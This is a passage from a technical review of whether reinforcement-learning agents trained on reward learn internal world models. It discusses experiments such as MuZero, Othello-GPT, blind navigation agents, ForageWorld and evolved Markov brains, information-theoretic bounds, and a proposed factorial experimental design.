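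In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They fed sequences of actions into each agent's model and compared the total discounted reward it predicted with the reward those actions earned.

Predictions for the agent's own policy were almost exact one or a few steps ahead, but the error grew steadily up to ten steps (five in Breakout), the furthest the model had been trained to predict. So the models weren't fully value equivalent even for the policy that had collected their data. The researchers then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in the pole task and of four actions in the others. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the error, and this pattern seemed to become clearer with more training. In the pole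 and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training also gave poor estimates for the better policies that the same agents adopted later.

These errors limited planning. MuZero normally searches the actions that its policy network already favours. He and colleagues removed that guidance so that the search treated all actions alike. To isolate the model's contribution, they also replaced the learned value estimates with random play inside the model. Planning then worked to some degree in the pole task and failed completely in the other two.

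The models were most accurate where the agents went, as one would expect if agents learn only what increases reward. But the agents also had little data about actions they rarely took, so a model trained on the same games to predict the next image might have been just as wrong about those actions. He et al. suggest comparing training targets in this way but didn't do so. They also didn't probe for facts unrelated to reward, so a MuZero agent could have modelled untried actions poorly and still have encoded a good deal about irrelevant parts of the screen. They limit their conclusions to MuZero itself, excluding variants whose models have additional training targets.

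### How much information a policy contains

A policy for reaching a single goal can require far less information than a full model of the world. In a world with 16 states and 4 actions, a deterministic policy specifies one of four actions for each state, which takes 2 bits per state and 32 bits in all. A complete table of deterministic transitions specifies one of 16 next states for each of the 64 combinations of state and action, which takes $64 \times 4 = 256$ bits. The policy can therefore hold at most an eighth of the table. If the agent always starts in the same state and reaches its goal in five moves, only five of the policy's entries affect its score, and those take 10 bits.

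This comparison is only an illustration, since it counts storage space and doesn't establish what a policy reveals about its environment. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, prove an exact result for a related case. Their agent sees the true state, has no memory and doesn't randomise. Its reward depends on the state and isn't the same everywhere. An observer knows the reward function but begins with no idea how the environment works, and treats every possible table of transition *probabilities* as equally likely. The observer then learns which policy is optimal. With $n$ states and $m$ actions, the mutual information between the environment $X$ and the optimal policy $\Pi$ (here a single policy, not a set) is

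$$I(X;\Pi) = n \log_2 m$$

For 16 states and 4 actions, learning the optimal policy again gives 32 bits of information about the environment. The proof uses a symmetry. If going north is optimal in some state, exchanging the effects of north and east there makes east optimal instead. Such exchanges can turn any environment where one policy is optimal into an equally likely environment where any other given policy is optimal. Each of the $4^{16}$ policies, about 4.3 billion, is therefore optimal in the same share of environments. Ties between policies have probability zero, so learning the optimal policy cuts the possibilities by a factor of 4.3 billion, which is 32 bits. The result holds whether the agent maximises discounted reward, total reward over a fixed period or average reward over time.

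The theorem depends on the observer's starting beliefs. Harwood and colleagues extend the proof to any prior that stays the same when the actions are relabelled, but someone who already knows that "north" usually moves an agent north doesn't have such a prior. A policy can never convey more than $n \log_2 m$ bits, and it will often convey less to an observer who knows something about the environment. The theorem also doesn't apply to the 256-bit table, because deterministic worlds have probability zero under the uniform prior. Ties between policies are common in such worlds.

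Harwood and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the "implicit world model" that optimal behaviour requires. The result partly supports both sides. Even an agent with a single goal must contain information about its environment, which contradicts the most extreme version of the view that reward selects only what pays. But a plain list of 16 actions contains all 32 bits. An observer could learn from the list which action is best in each state, given the reward, but not where any action leads.

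The same arithmetic also shows a weakness in the capacity argument. With more than eight goals, a list of actions for each would take more than 256 bits, so an agent short of space could do better to store the transition table once and plan. This estimate ignores the space and computing time that planning needs, as well as the overlap between policies for similar goals, so the real crossover would come at a higher number of goals. Still, limited capacity favours discarding the model only when the agent has few goals. Q-values are another exception, because they are real numbers and can hold far more than 2 bits per state.

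### The dispute over Othello-GPT

Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, and Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued about this question in an online discussion of Othello-GPT, the move-predicting network mentioned earlier whose internal activity contained the state of the board. In Othello, two players place discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. Someone suggested first training such a network to predict legal moves, so that it would learn the board, then freezing those layers and training new ones on top to win.

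Branwen expected this to fail if training went on long enough. He thought networks trained to win would converge on optimal play, become value equivalent and ignore every part of the board that didn't affect the result. He imagined a version of Othello with a button that wins the game on the first move. The optimal agent would press it and need no knowledge of Othello. He also pointed to chess endgame databases, which play perfectly but contain nothing that looks like a concept of chess.

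Turner doubted that results about the limit of training apply to real networks. Many networks can produce the same optimal policy, some using a model of the board and others using rules of thumb, so optimality doesn't determine how a network works internally. He thought it more useful to ask which internal mechanisms training tends to produce from a given starting network. Developers also stop training language models long before convergence, because continuing isn't worth the extra computation.

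Branwen partly agreed. He expected most agents outside simple problems to fall short of the optimum and keep traces of what they had learned before. For instance, a large language model used to control a robot would probably keep most of its irrelevant knowledge, while a small, specialised network trained to imitate that robot would probably lose much of it or never acquire it.

After this concession, the disagreement is mainly about how often real training comes close to the limit. The button example shows what an optimal agent can do without, but an agent that played thousands of games before finding the button might know a lot about Othello, and the reward would not make it forget. The endgame databases are awkward evidence for an argument from capacity, because they are enormous, while the rules of chess fit on a few pages. They can do without a model partly because they had no size limit.

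Branwen also thought that Othello-GPT itself supported him, because a version trained on skilled games represented the board less accurately. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained one copy of the network on championship games and another on random legal games. They then trained small non-linear networks as probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. The table gives their probe error at the best layer of each copy.

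| Network | Games used in training | Illegal moves among its top predictions | Probe error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | 93.29% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | About 112,000 | 5.17% | 9.4% |
| Random legal games | 20 million | 0.01% | 1.7% |

The network trained on championship games did represent the board less accurately. But comparing the two networks can't show what reward preserves or discards, because the researchers trained both to predict the next move in a list. Although the championship players were trying to win, the network that learned from their games got no reward for winning and was not penalized for predicting a bad move that a player had really made. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, a 2023 follow-up study, draws the same contrast between Othello-GPT's training and that of AlphaZero, a program trained to win.

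A simpler explanation for the gap is that the second network was trained on almost 180 times as many games. Random games also contain many positions that skilled players would avoid, so predicting legal moves in them may require a more complete representation of the board. Even so, the championship network achieved about two thirds of the reduction in probe error that the other network did. A fair test would train two copies of the same architecture on the same number of games, one to predict moves and the other to win, and then probe both for squares that no longer affect the result.

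## The claim that training conditions decide what is learned

If optimal play doesn't determine how a network works internally, as Turner argued in reply to Branwen, what an agent learns may depend on the conditions of its training. The main conditions that might matter are what the agent can see, how varied its tasks are, how long it must retain information, and what other objectives its training includes.

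The recovery theorems of Cifuentes and of Richens and colleagues are compatible with this view because they do not establish what kind of training would produce a capable agent.

### When stored responses run out

One argument for the view starts with an agent that is only a table. Training fills the table with situations and a good response to each, and in a new situation the agent uses the response stored for the most similar one. Let $E$ be the set of possible situations, $T$ the stored ones and $D$ a measure of how different two situations are. The average distance from a situation to its nearest entry is then

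$$\bar d = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in E} \min_{t \in T} D(e, t)$$

Let $g(r)$ be the greatest distance at which a borrowed response still earns a fraction $r$ of the best possible reward. While $\bar d$ is below $g(r)$, the table is good enough. If $\bar d$ is larger and the agent has no memory for more entries, it would do better to infer its situation from its observations and choose an action accordingly. By this argument, the agent should learn a state representation, something like a belief, but not necessarily a transition function.

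In a maze with one fixed layout, a lookup table needs only a few entries. If the maze has 20 corridors, each open or blocked at random in every episode, there are about a million layouts, and a table with 1,000 entries covers about 0.1% of them. The entry for the most similar layout may not help either, because blocking a single corridor can reverse the best route.

That example shows why the condition is hard to check. Repainting every wall changes all the observations but leaves the best actions the same, while blocking one corridor changes many of the best actions even though few observations change. A useful $D$ has to reflect which actions work where, so an experimenter would need to know the best actions before calculating it.

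The argument also leaves out simple rules, which are neither a table of stored responses nor a model. Braitenberg's vehicle can follow such a rule to find a lamp in any position, and a person can get out of many mazes by keeping one hand on the wall. When stored responses can't cover every situation, training favours something more general, but that could be a simple rule. A model has an advantage only if no simple rule performs well enough, so what is learned depends on the required standard of performance as well as the variety of situations.

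### Hiding the observations

In 2019, researchers tested whether an agent would learn to predict if it could rarely see. Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, gave an agent two networks: a policy, and a second network $M$ that could stand in for the environment. At each step the policy received the real observation with probability $p$, the *peek probability*. Otherwise it received the output of $M$, calculated from the previous input and the last action:

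$$\tilde o_{t+1} = \begin{cases} o_{t+1} & \text{with probability } p \\ M(\tilde o_t, a_t) & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}$$

The policy received no indication of whether its input was a real observation or $M$'s output. With $p = 0.05$, real observations came 20 steps apart on average, and in between $M$ worked from its own output, so its errors could build up. The reward always came from the real environment. Freeman and colleagues trained the policy and $M$ together to increase that reward, using a method closely related to simulated evolution, and never rewarded $M$ for accurate predictions.

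They first showed how inaccurate a useful model can be. In units where the pole's length and the cart's mass are both 1, a nearly upright pole on a heavy cart obeys roughly

$$\ddot\theta = 10\,\theta + u, \qquad u = u_1\theta + u_2\dot\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the pole's angle from the vertical and $u$ is the control force. The pole stays up if $u_1$ is below −10 and $u_2$ is below 0. An agent whose model has gravity twice as strong might choose $u_1 = -25$ and $u_2 = -3$, which also balances the real pole. An agent whose model has gravity half as strong might settle for $u_1 = -8$, and the real pole would fall. The model can be badly wrong, as long as it is wrong in a harmless direction.

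The main experiments used harder tasks. In the first, the pole hangs down at the start, and the agent has to swing it up and balance it. The agent still managed this with 90% of observations hidden, and about half the time with 95% hidden. In a car-racing game, where the agent saw a compressed version of the screen, it could still get round the track with 70% of frames hidden.

Freeman and colleagues tested what $M$ had learned about the pole by training new policies entirely inside $M$ and then moving them to the real environment. The most useful models came from peek probabilities of about 3–5%. Policies trained in them could swing the real pole up and balance it briefly. At high peek probabilities the agent didn't need $M$, and $M$ didn't learn the dynamics. Some of the models trained only on reward beat a model of the same size trained explicitly to predict, but they did not beat a predictive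 model ten times as wide.

One learned model wrongly had the pole come to rest at a tilt instead of upright. Freeman and colleagues explain that the agent relied on $M$ mainly to swing the pole up, because balancing is easier and an occasional real observation is enough to correct the agent. The racing model was also wrong, and tended to ignore the car's forward motion unless a turn appeared in its observations or its own predictions.

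In the third task, an agent collected apples and avoided fires on a 12 × 12 grid, seeing only the 5 × 5 area around itself. An accurate model would shift the whole picture one cell whenever the agent moved. A typical convolutional model, which applies the same small calculation everywhere in the picture, did this reliably only when the agent moved down or right. The agent could earn its reward without accurate predictions for moves up or left.

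Fully connected networks had nearly nine times as many parameters as the convolutional ones and could have learned a better model if trained directly on prediction. When trained on reward, they scored somewhat lower than the convolutional networks, and their outputs bore no recognisable relation to the next observation. The policy apparently used these outputs as a code that only it could interpret. Hiding observations therefore makes the agent need information from elsewhere, but the architecture affects whether the network supplies it as anything like a prediction.

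The experiment varied only $p$, but lowering $p$ has several effects at once. With fewer real observations, prediction is more useful, information must be kept for longer, and the task is harder to learn. If agents do badly at very low $p$, they may have had too little contact with the environment to learn anything. The policy also had no memory of its own, so information could be kept between observations only in the output of $M$. An agent with ordinary recurrent memory might have solved the problem differently.

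### Navigating without sight

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) removed the agent's vision and gave it a general-purpose recurrent memory. They trained it in 483 digital copies of real buildings. In each episode, the agent had to reach a point given relative to its start, such as 5 metres north and 2 metres west. It could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees or stop. It received its position and heading relative to the start, but no information about walls. It earned reward for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it.

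In 18 buildings it had never entered, the agent reached the goal in 95.1% of 1,008 episodes. Its path efficiency, which compares the shortest path with the one taken and counts failures as zero, was 62.9%. For comparison, a hand-written rule heads for the goal and, on hitting a wall, follows it until the way is clear. With outside help on whether to turn left or right, the rule succeeded every time, but its efficiency was only 46%. New buildings alone therefore don't make a map necessary, at least with that help, but a map becomes useful when shorter paths earn more reward.

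Without memory, the agent's success was close to zero. When Wijmans and colleagues restricted a trained agent's memory to its most recent steps, performance kept improving until the limit reached about 1,000 steps, over which the agent travels about 89 metres. This is probably only a rough measure of how much memory the agent needs, because it had never trained under such a limit. Agents trained with limited memory did better than those restricted after training, but even with 256 steps, the longest limit that was practical to train, they fell short of agents with unlimited memory.

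To see what the memory contained, they copied it at the end of a journey into a second blind agent, trained to use such memories, and sent that agent on the same journey. The second agent's efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first. Second agents given an empty memory, or one produced by an untrained network moved along the same path, scored about 72%, which is 13 points lower. So the learned memory accounts for about 13 of the 22 points. The rest must come from other differences, such as leaving out journeys on which the first agent had failed.

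The researchers also trained a decoder to draw a floor plan from the final memory, covering only places within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. They scored each plan by dividing the area it shared with the true plan by the area covered by either one. The average score was 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for untrained networks. Part of each drawing came from what the decoder had learned about buildings. If the agent had followed one wall, the decoder often added a parallel one to make a corridor.

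In a sample of 216 episodes, 62% contained at least one loop in which the agent left and returned without making progress, and these loops averaged 101 steps. A decoder trained to recover the agent's past positions made larger errors for positions on the loops than for those on the rest of the route. The second agent also tended to leave the loops out. The agent's memory was reset for every episode, so remembering a dead end it had already left would have helped it little. The agents built selective maps, as one would expect if reward favours useful information.

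Agents trained in a single building took almost perfectly efficient paths there and failed every episode in a new one. This fits the argument about stored responses, but these agents also used coordinates fixed to the building instead of to their starting point. Either the single building or the fixed coordinates could have encouraged memorising. The network's weights could also store the layout, which then wouldn't show up as a map built during the episode.

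The other comparison was with an agent that had a depth camera. Floor plans decoded from its memory had an overlap of 40.1%, below the 42.9% for an untrained network with the same camera. On a measure that gave equal weight to free and blocked areas, the trained agent scored higher, 61.8% to 53.1%. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that sight offers easier solutions than building a map. But the sighted agent also differed in its network, training buildings and test buildings, so the effect of sight alone is unknown.

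Later work supports the general finding more than the explanation. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (Jin and Jia, 2025) describes a recurrent agent trained on sparse reward in randomly generated mazes. The agent's internal activity had a close linear relation to its paths, and disturbing the most informative parts of that activity sharply reduced its performance. *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues, 2022) reports that sighted agents also encoded spatial information, including which nearby places they could reach and how far they had come from the start. This is less than a floor plan, but it suggests that sight may change what an agent stores without removing the need to store anything.

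### ForageWorld and an added objective

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) introduces ForageWorld, an environment where agents have to work out their own position, unlike the blind agents, which received theirs at every step. Each episode takes place in a new arena, a grid of 96 × 96 cells of which the agent sees a 9 × 11 window. The agent has to find water and cows, sleep, and avoid predators. Cows become scarce where it has eaten, so it must keep moving between patches of food.

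The reward depends only on four internal quantities:

$$R = 0.1 \times \left(1 + \sum_{x} \operatorname{sign}(x - 5)\right)$$

where $x$ stands in turn for health, food, drink and energy. The agent gets 0.5 per step while all four are above 5, and 0.2 less for each one that is below.

Most of the agents had a second objective. The network had to estimate its current position relative to the start, using the same recurrent activity that determined its actions, and training penalised the squared error. Simmons-Edler and colleagues sometimes call this a predictive objective, but the network estimates where the agent is now rather than predicting what it will see next. Computing the error also requires the agent's true position, so this objective adds information to training that the reward doesn't provide.

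The researchers measured performance, movement patterns, choices between food patches and how well a linear decoder could recover positions from the recurrent activity. With the added objective, the decoder could recover the agent's position up to 50–100 steps in the past or future. Without the objective, decoding fell to chance, and performance fell in large arenas but not in small ones.

This is the clearest case of a training condition changing what a network represents. The agents trained on reward alone could survive without representing their position in a form that a linear decoder could read. They may have stored it in a more complicated form, or relied on landmarks and habits. The difference between arena sizes suggests that knowing their position matters more when food is far apart.

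The decoding of future positions disappears without the position objective, so it isn't a product of reward alone. This limits the claim by Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in a later article also titled *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, that the decoding is a strong sign of planning that emerged without any training for it. The decoding also doesn't have to reflect planning, because an agent's future position can be partly predicted from its current one. For example, an agent near the eastern edge of a bounded arena will, on average, be further west 100 steps later.

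The two accounts also emphasise different things about behaviour. The 2026 article credits the added objective with producing complex, animal-like behaviour, while the 2025 paper reports that removing it had little effect on movement patterns. An analysis of 7,978 choices found that agents preferred patches they had visited recently and where they had seen more cows. Those agents had all trained with the position objective, so the analysis can't show whether reward alone would produce the same preferences. Memory had a clearer effect, as agents without a recurrent network did much worse and often got stuck in small loops.

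### Conditions that favour a world model

The experiments and later studies suggest seven conditions, some with much better support than others.

- *The current observation leaves out something the best action depends on.* This is the condition that Freeman and colleagues imposed directly. More recently, *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator* (2025) compared an agent that had sparse input with a recurrent agent that had dense visual input. The second agent's routes converged less before reaching the goal, which looked more like visual search than like following familiar paths. The agents also had different architectures, however.
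- *The environment varies too much to memorise.* *ReLIC* (2024) reports that agents learned to use their experience within an episode only when the training data were too diverse to overfit, which the researchers achieved by rearranging the objects in each scene. *Context and Diversity Matter* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for networks trained on prediction. With few environments, a network can recognise which one it is in, and with many, it does better to learn the new one from recent observations. Whether the same threshold applies to reward training is an open question.
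- *Information stays useful long after the agent receives it.* The blind agents and the failures of memoryless foragers support this, though an agent can store a useful fact without modelling how the world changes.
- *Simple rules earn noticeably less.* The wall-following comparison supports this condition, which could explain why difficult environments don't always produce models.
- *The agent learns to use the information.* *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) varied how often a landmark and a shortcut were available during training. Early access to the landmark strengthened its encoding, but the encoding went on developing more robustly in agents that learned to navigate by it, however often they encountered it.
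- *Another objective requires the information.* ForageWorld supports this for position. In *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), one common type of network learned maze representations that slowed later learning, unless its training included well-chosen extra tasks. But prediction isn't always helpful. *Predictive auxiliary objectives in deep RL mimic learning in the brain* (2023) found that predicting more than one step ahead helped agents adapt to new reward locations, while in another test every predictive objective did worse than one without prediction.
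- *The network can easily express the model.* The convolutional networks on the apple grid are the best evidence here, since they produced better predictions than networks with far more parameters.

### A design to separate them

In most of these experiments, several conditions changed together. A *factorial design* avoids this by training agents under every combination of them. Suppose researchers measure how much of a map they can decode from trained agents, beyond what they can decode from untrained ones, and get these invented results:

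| | One layout | New layout every episode |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Blind | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Comparing only the top-left and bottom-right cells would show a gain of 0.55 but not where it came from. The full table shows that blindness alone adds 0.05 and variety alone adds 0.05. The remaining 0.45 is the *interaction*, the part that appears only when both are present:

$$(0.60 - 0.10) - (0.10 - 0.05) = 0.45$$

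A real test would need at least four factors, each with a control that keeps it separate from the others.

| Factor | Two settings | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Sight | Nearby walls visible or blanked out | Network, training layouts and test layouts |
| Variety | One layout or a new one every episode | Coordinates measured from the starting point |
| Memory | A sign showing which door is unlocked, 5 or 100 steps before the doors | Total distance and number of turns |
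| Added objective | Estimate the true position or a position taken from another episode | Network and weight given to the objective |

The sign lets experimenters vary memory without varying sight. Sighted agents see the sign once and then lose sight of it, while blind agents receive the same message as a signal. The false positions in the last row give both groups an extra objective of the same form, but only one group gets useful information from it. Another group with no added objective would show the effect of reward alone. Every group could also include an irrelevant variable, such as the lamp, to test whether agents learn more than the task requires.

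Researchers should test untrained networks in every combination, because what an agent sees can change the baseline, as it did for the sighted navigation agents. They should also compare agents at equal reward, not only after equal training. Otherwise a harder condition might seem to prevent agents from learning a world model when it has only slowed their learning.

The four factors give 16 combinations, so ten runs of each would make 160 training runs. A run in ForageWorld typically took 24–48 hours on one GPU, so the design would need 160–320 days of GPU time at that scale. A grid of a few dozen cells would take far less computation and would let the experimenter calculate the exact belief each agent ought to have.

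## Whether agents keep information that reward never uses

Lambrechts and colleagues tested directly whether training on reward removes information that is irrelevant to reward. They added variables that never affect reward to two memory tasks and tracked how much information recurrent networks held about those variables during training. The amount usually fell, but not to zero, and the fall has more than one possible explanation.

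### Irrelevant variables in two memory tasks

One task was the T-Maze with a corridor of 50 cells. The other was Mountain Hike, in which an agent crosses a map towards a summit and observes only a noisy reading of its altitude. The researchers added one or four irrelevant variables to these tasks. Each was a random walk, a number that changes at every step by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The agent saw each variable's current value with noise of the same size added. The researchers used Q-learning to train small recurrent networks with a hidden state of 32 units, and ran training four times for each of five types of recurrent cell.

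The second network that estimates mutual information, $T$, learns to give high scores to real pairs of hidden state and belief, which come from the same moment, and low scores to pairs that the researchers have shuffled. The scores give a lower bound:

$$I(H;B) \geq \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\left[T(h,b)\right] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\left[e^{T(h,b)}\right]$$

Suppose the hidden state stores a left or right signal perfectly. Real pairs then always match, and shuffled pairs match half the time. If $T$ gives matches a score of 1 and mismatches a score of −1, the bound is 0.57 nats, or 0.82 bits after dividing by $\ln 2$. Moving the two scores further apart brings the bound closer to the true value of 1 bit.

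In the T-Maze without irrelevant variables, the correlation between the estimates and the agents' return was 0.82. In four other environments, it was between 0.53 and 0.60. No agent in the 50-cell maze reached the highest return with less than 5 bits.

The best policy needs only one bit of memory, so at least four of the five bits must concern the agent's position in the corridor. The agents probably kept this information because Q-values depend on position. With a reward of 4 and a discount factor of 0.98, the value of the best action rises from about 1.46 at the start to 4 at the junction, so a network can't predict it accurately without information about the agent's position. Lambrechts and colleagues note that the Q-function generally requires more information than the optimal policy does. Their agents did keep information that they didn't need for choosing actions, but their training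 method needed it.

The random walks didn't help even with predicting value. In networks built from gated recurrent units, information about the walks fell during training in both tasks, while information about the relevant variables rose. Both trends continued long after the agent had reached the optimal policy. The paper plots these changes but doesn't state their size in bits. When the T-Maze had four irrelevant variables, the networks still held more information about those variables than about the maze at the end of training.

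### What the fall in information means

The high level at the end is less surprising than it sounds, because the agent gets a new reading of each random walk at every step, whereas the lamp in the corridor disappears from view. After the first few steps, the correct estimate moves about 62% of the way towards each new reading, so it depends mostly on recent input. By step 25, the latest reading alone provides about 3 bits about the centre of the correct belief. Four random walks would provide about 12 bits, compared with at most 6.67 bits about the maze. A network could hold those 12 bits just by passing its current input into its hidden state, without keeping track of anything.

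Changes in behaviour could explain part of the fall. An agent that wanders can stay in the 50-cell maze until the 150-step episode limit, while an optimal agent leaves after 51 steps. A random walk has a standard deviation of about 12 after 150 steps and about 7 after 50. As the agent improves and its episodes get shorter, the irrelevant variables have less time to spread out, so there is less to know about them. The estimate could therefore fall even if the network processed them as before.

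This can't explain the decline after the agent reached the optimal policy, because its episodes were no longer getting shorter. Reward can't explain it directly either, since the agent already earned as much as possible. A more likely cause is that Q-learning keeps correcting errors in the predicted values. The true value doesn't depend on the random walks, so any influence they have on the prediction is an error, which training tends to remove. This correction wouldn't remove information that never reaches the output.

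The bistable recurrent cell was an exception, in that its information about a single random walk in the T-Maze didn't fall. With four random walks, neither this cell nor the long short-term memory cell came close to the best return. In Mountain Hike, agents also took longer to reach the optimal policy when there were more irrelevant variables. Irrelevant input therefore seems to have hurt the performance of these small networks, as expected from the capacity argument, although it could also have slowed learning just by adding noise.

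*Enhancing Tactile-based Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control* (2025) gives another reason for caution about mutual information. In a ball-bouncing task, an agent trained only on reward had more information about the true state than agents also trained on self-supervised objectives. The paper attributes this mainly to the agent having learned to trap the ball, a repetitive motion that inflated the measure. In a second task, the best agent with an added objective had nearly three times as much information as the reward-only agent. Lambrechts and colleagues repeated their measurements in their original tasks on episodes with six levels of random action, and the information about relevant variables still rose.

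### Whether larger networks would behave the same way

A network with 32 hidden units may have to discard information that a larger one could easily keep. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) suggests one way a larger network might do so. It found evidence that transformers trained to predict interacting processes represent beliefs in separate factors, which can be altered individually. If a large network trained on reward also stored a random walk separately from the variables it needs, the random walk might not interfere with them, and training might not remove it. But these transformers learned by prediction, so the finding doesn't show whether reward training would produce or preserve such an arrangement.

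Extra information can still make learning harder. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) compared ways of encoding a belief before passing it to an agent, keeping the learning algorithm and policy network the same. An encoding that allowed the belief to be reconstructed accurately wasn't always a good input for control. Pretraining on a specific task often helped, but it hurt when it discarded information about uncertainty that the agent needed to decide what to look at next. A variable that seems irrelevant to the final choice may therefore still matter to an agent that has to gather information, and an experimenter needs to rule this out before calling the variable irrelevant.

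### Representation in evolved networks

Simulated evolution has nothing like the error correction in Q-learning. It can remove useless information only if a network without that information scores better, or if random mutations destroy it.

In *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012) evolved agents for a variant of Beer's falling-object task. Blocks two or four units wide fall diagonally through a 20 × 20 world, and the agent at the bottom has to catch the small ones and avoid the large ones. Its four upward-facing sensors have a two-unit gap in the middle, so a single reading often doesn't reveal the block's size. A single reading also doesn't show which way the block is moving, so the agent has to compare readings from different times.

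The researchers wanted to measure what an agent knows beyond what it can currently sense. For the environment $E$, the internal states $M$ and the sensors $S$, their measure is the mutual information between $E$ and $M$ given $S$, which is the same as

$$R = I(E; M, S) - I(E; S)$$

In the corridor with the lamp, an agent that copies the visible signal into its memory has $R = 0$, because the copy adds nothing to what the sensors provide. Three steps later the agent can't see the signal, so the same memory gives $R = 1$ bit. A camera always has $R = 0$, however detailed its pictures, because its internal state depends only on what it senses at that moment.

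Marstaller and colleagues tested artificial neural networks whose connections could evolve and networks of logic gates, which they call Markov brains. Each network had ten internal units. They evolved populations of 100 networks for 10,000 generations and repeated this 200 times for each type. Each network faced all 80 combinations of starting position, block size and direction. A correct decision multiplied its score by 1.1, and a mistake divided it by 1.1.

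Random networks had low values of $R$ and rarely performed well. During evolution, $R$ and performance rose on average in both types, more so in the Markov brains. The Markov brains evolved perfect performance in 18 of the 200 runs, while the best neural network made 77 correct decisions out of 80. Internal states held more information about the environment two steps earlier than about its current state, which fits the need to compare readings.

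The link between representation and performance was less consistent than these averages suggest. The rank correlation between $R$ and performance was 0.55 among the final Markov brains, but −0.10 among the neural networks, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. In an earlier experiment with fixed-layout neural networks, $R$ stayed roughly constant even as performance improved.

The measure may have contributed to this difference. The neural networks' internal units took values between −1 and 1, but the researchers recorded only whether each value was above or below 0. They argue that this doesn't bias $R$, but their argument applies to fine subdivisions, not to a division into two parts. Discarding the exact values can only reduce the measured information, so $R$ may have understated what the networks represented.

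The experiment also provides little evidence about whether agents keep useless information. To calculate $R$, the researchers chose four facts about the world that they considered important for the task: whether a sensor was active, whether the block was to the left or right, how large it was and which way it was moving. The rise in $R$ therefore shows that selection for performance can produce representations of useful facts. Testing whether agents also keep useless information would require adding a fact that has no bearing on whether to catch the block, such as a colour that the agent sees only when the block first appears.

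### Does fitness beat truth?

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues argue that natural selection generally works against accurate perception. They compare perception to a computer desktop, whose icons are useful because they hide what happens inside the machine. Their best-known argument is a theorem by Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*. It compares two strategies for choosing among territories. Both have the same senses, prior beliefs and payoffs.

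The "truth" strategy finds the most probable state of each territory, looks up the payoff for that state and picks the territory with the highest payoff. The "fitness-only" strategy averages each territory's payoffs over all possible states, weighted by probability, and picks the territory with the highest average.

Suppose a creature can feed in a light or a dark patch. A medium amount of food is worth 10, a large amount is worth 4 because it attracts predators, and a small amount is worth nothing.

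| Patch | Small amount (worth 0) | Medium amount (worth 10) | Large amount (worth 4) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 4.2 |
| Dark | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 3.4 |

The light patch most probably holds a small amount, worth 0, and the dark patch a large amount, worth 4. The truth strategy therefore picks the dark patch and earns 3.4 on average, while the fitness-only strategy picks the light patch and earns 4.2. The fitness-only strategy can never do worse on average, because it always picks the option with the highest expected payoff. As *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) summarises the theorem, the fitness-first animal drives the truth-first animal to extinction.

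The truth strategy loses because it reduces each belief to a single guess, not because it has too much information about the world. The fitness-only strategy uses all the probabilities. An agent that acts optimally on its beliefs, in the usual reinforcement learning sense, follows the fitness-only strategy. The theorem is therefore poor evidence that selection removes accurate information.

*Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* discusses whether the fitness-first animal needs true beliefs or can rely on a shortcut. In the example, it could work out the averages from its beliefs about food or simply store 4.2 and 3.4. As with the two agents on the slippery floor, the difference would appear only after a change. If the predators left and a large amount became worth 10 and a medium amount 4, an animal with the full beliefs could switch at once to the dark patch, now worth 6.4 against 4.2.

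### When accurate perception has a cost

A companion paper, *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (Prakash, Fields and colleagues, 2020), compares ways of perceiving instead of ways of choosing. It describes a creature that sees only two shades. If more food is always better, the creature does best when it sees large amounts as light and small amounts as dark. If a medium amount is best, it does better to see medium amounts as light and all others as dark, so its vision no longer preserves the order from less to more.

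They also prove that as the numbers of world states and payoff values grow, the share of payoff functions that preserve such an order approaches zero. For example, with four amounts of food and four possible payoffs, there are 256 payoff functions, and in 35 of them (14%) the payoff never falls as the amount rises. With ten of each, the share drops to about one in 100,000. But this calculation gives equal weight to every function, including those in which the payoff jumps up and down at random as the amount rises. In nature, similar amounts often have similar payoffs, so the count may be a poor guide to which functions are likely.

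The creature's problem also comes partly from having only two shades. With a third, it could distinguish small, medium and large amounts and do equally well under either payoff function. *When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) shows this more generally in a world with four equally likely states, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11. The task is to name the first digit. An agent that distinguishes only the first two states from the last two has 1 bit of information and is always right. An agent that confuses 00 with 10 but recognises the other two states has more information, 1.5 bits on average, but is right only 75% of the time because it has to guess the first digit when the state is 00 or 10.

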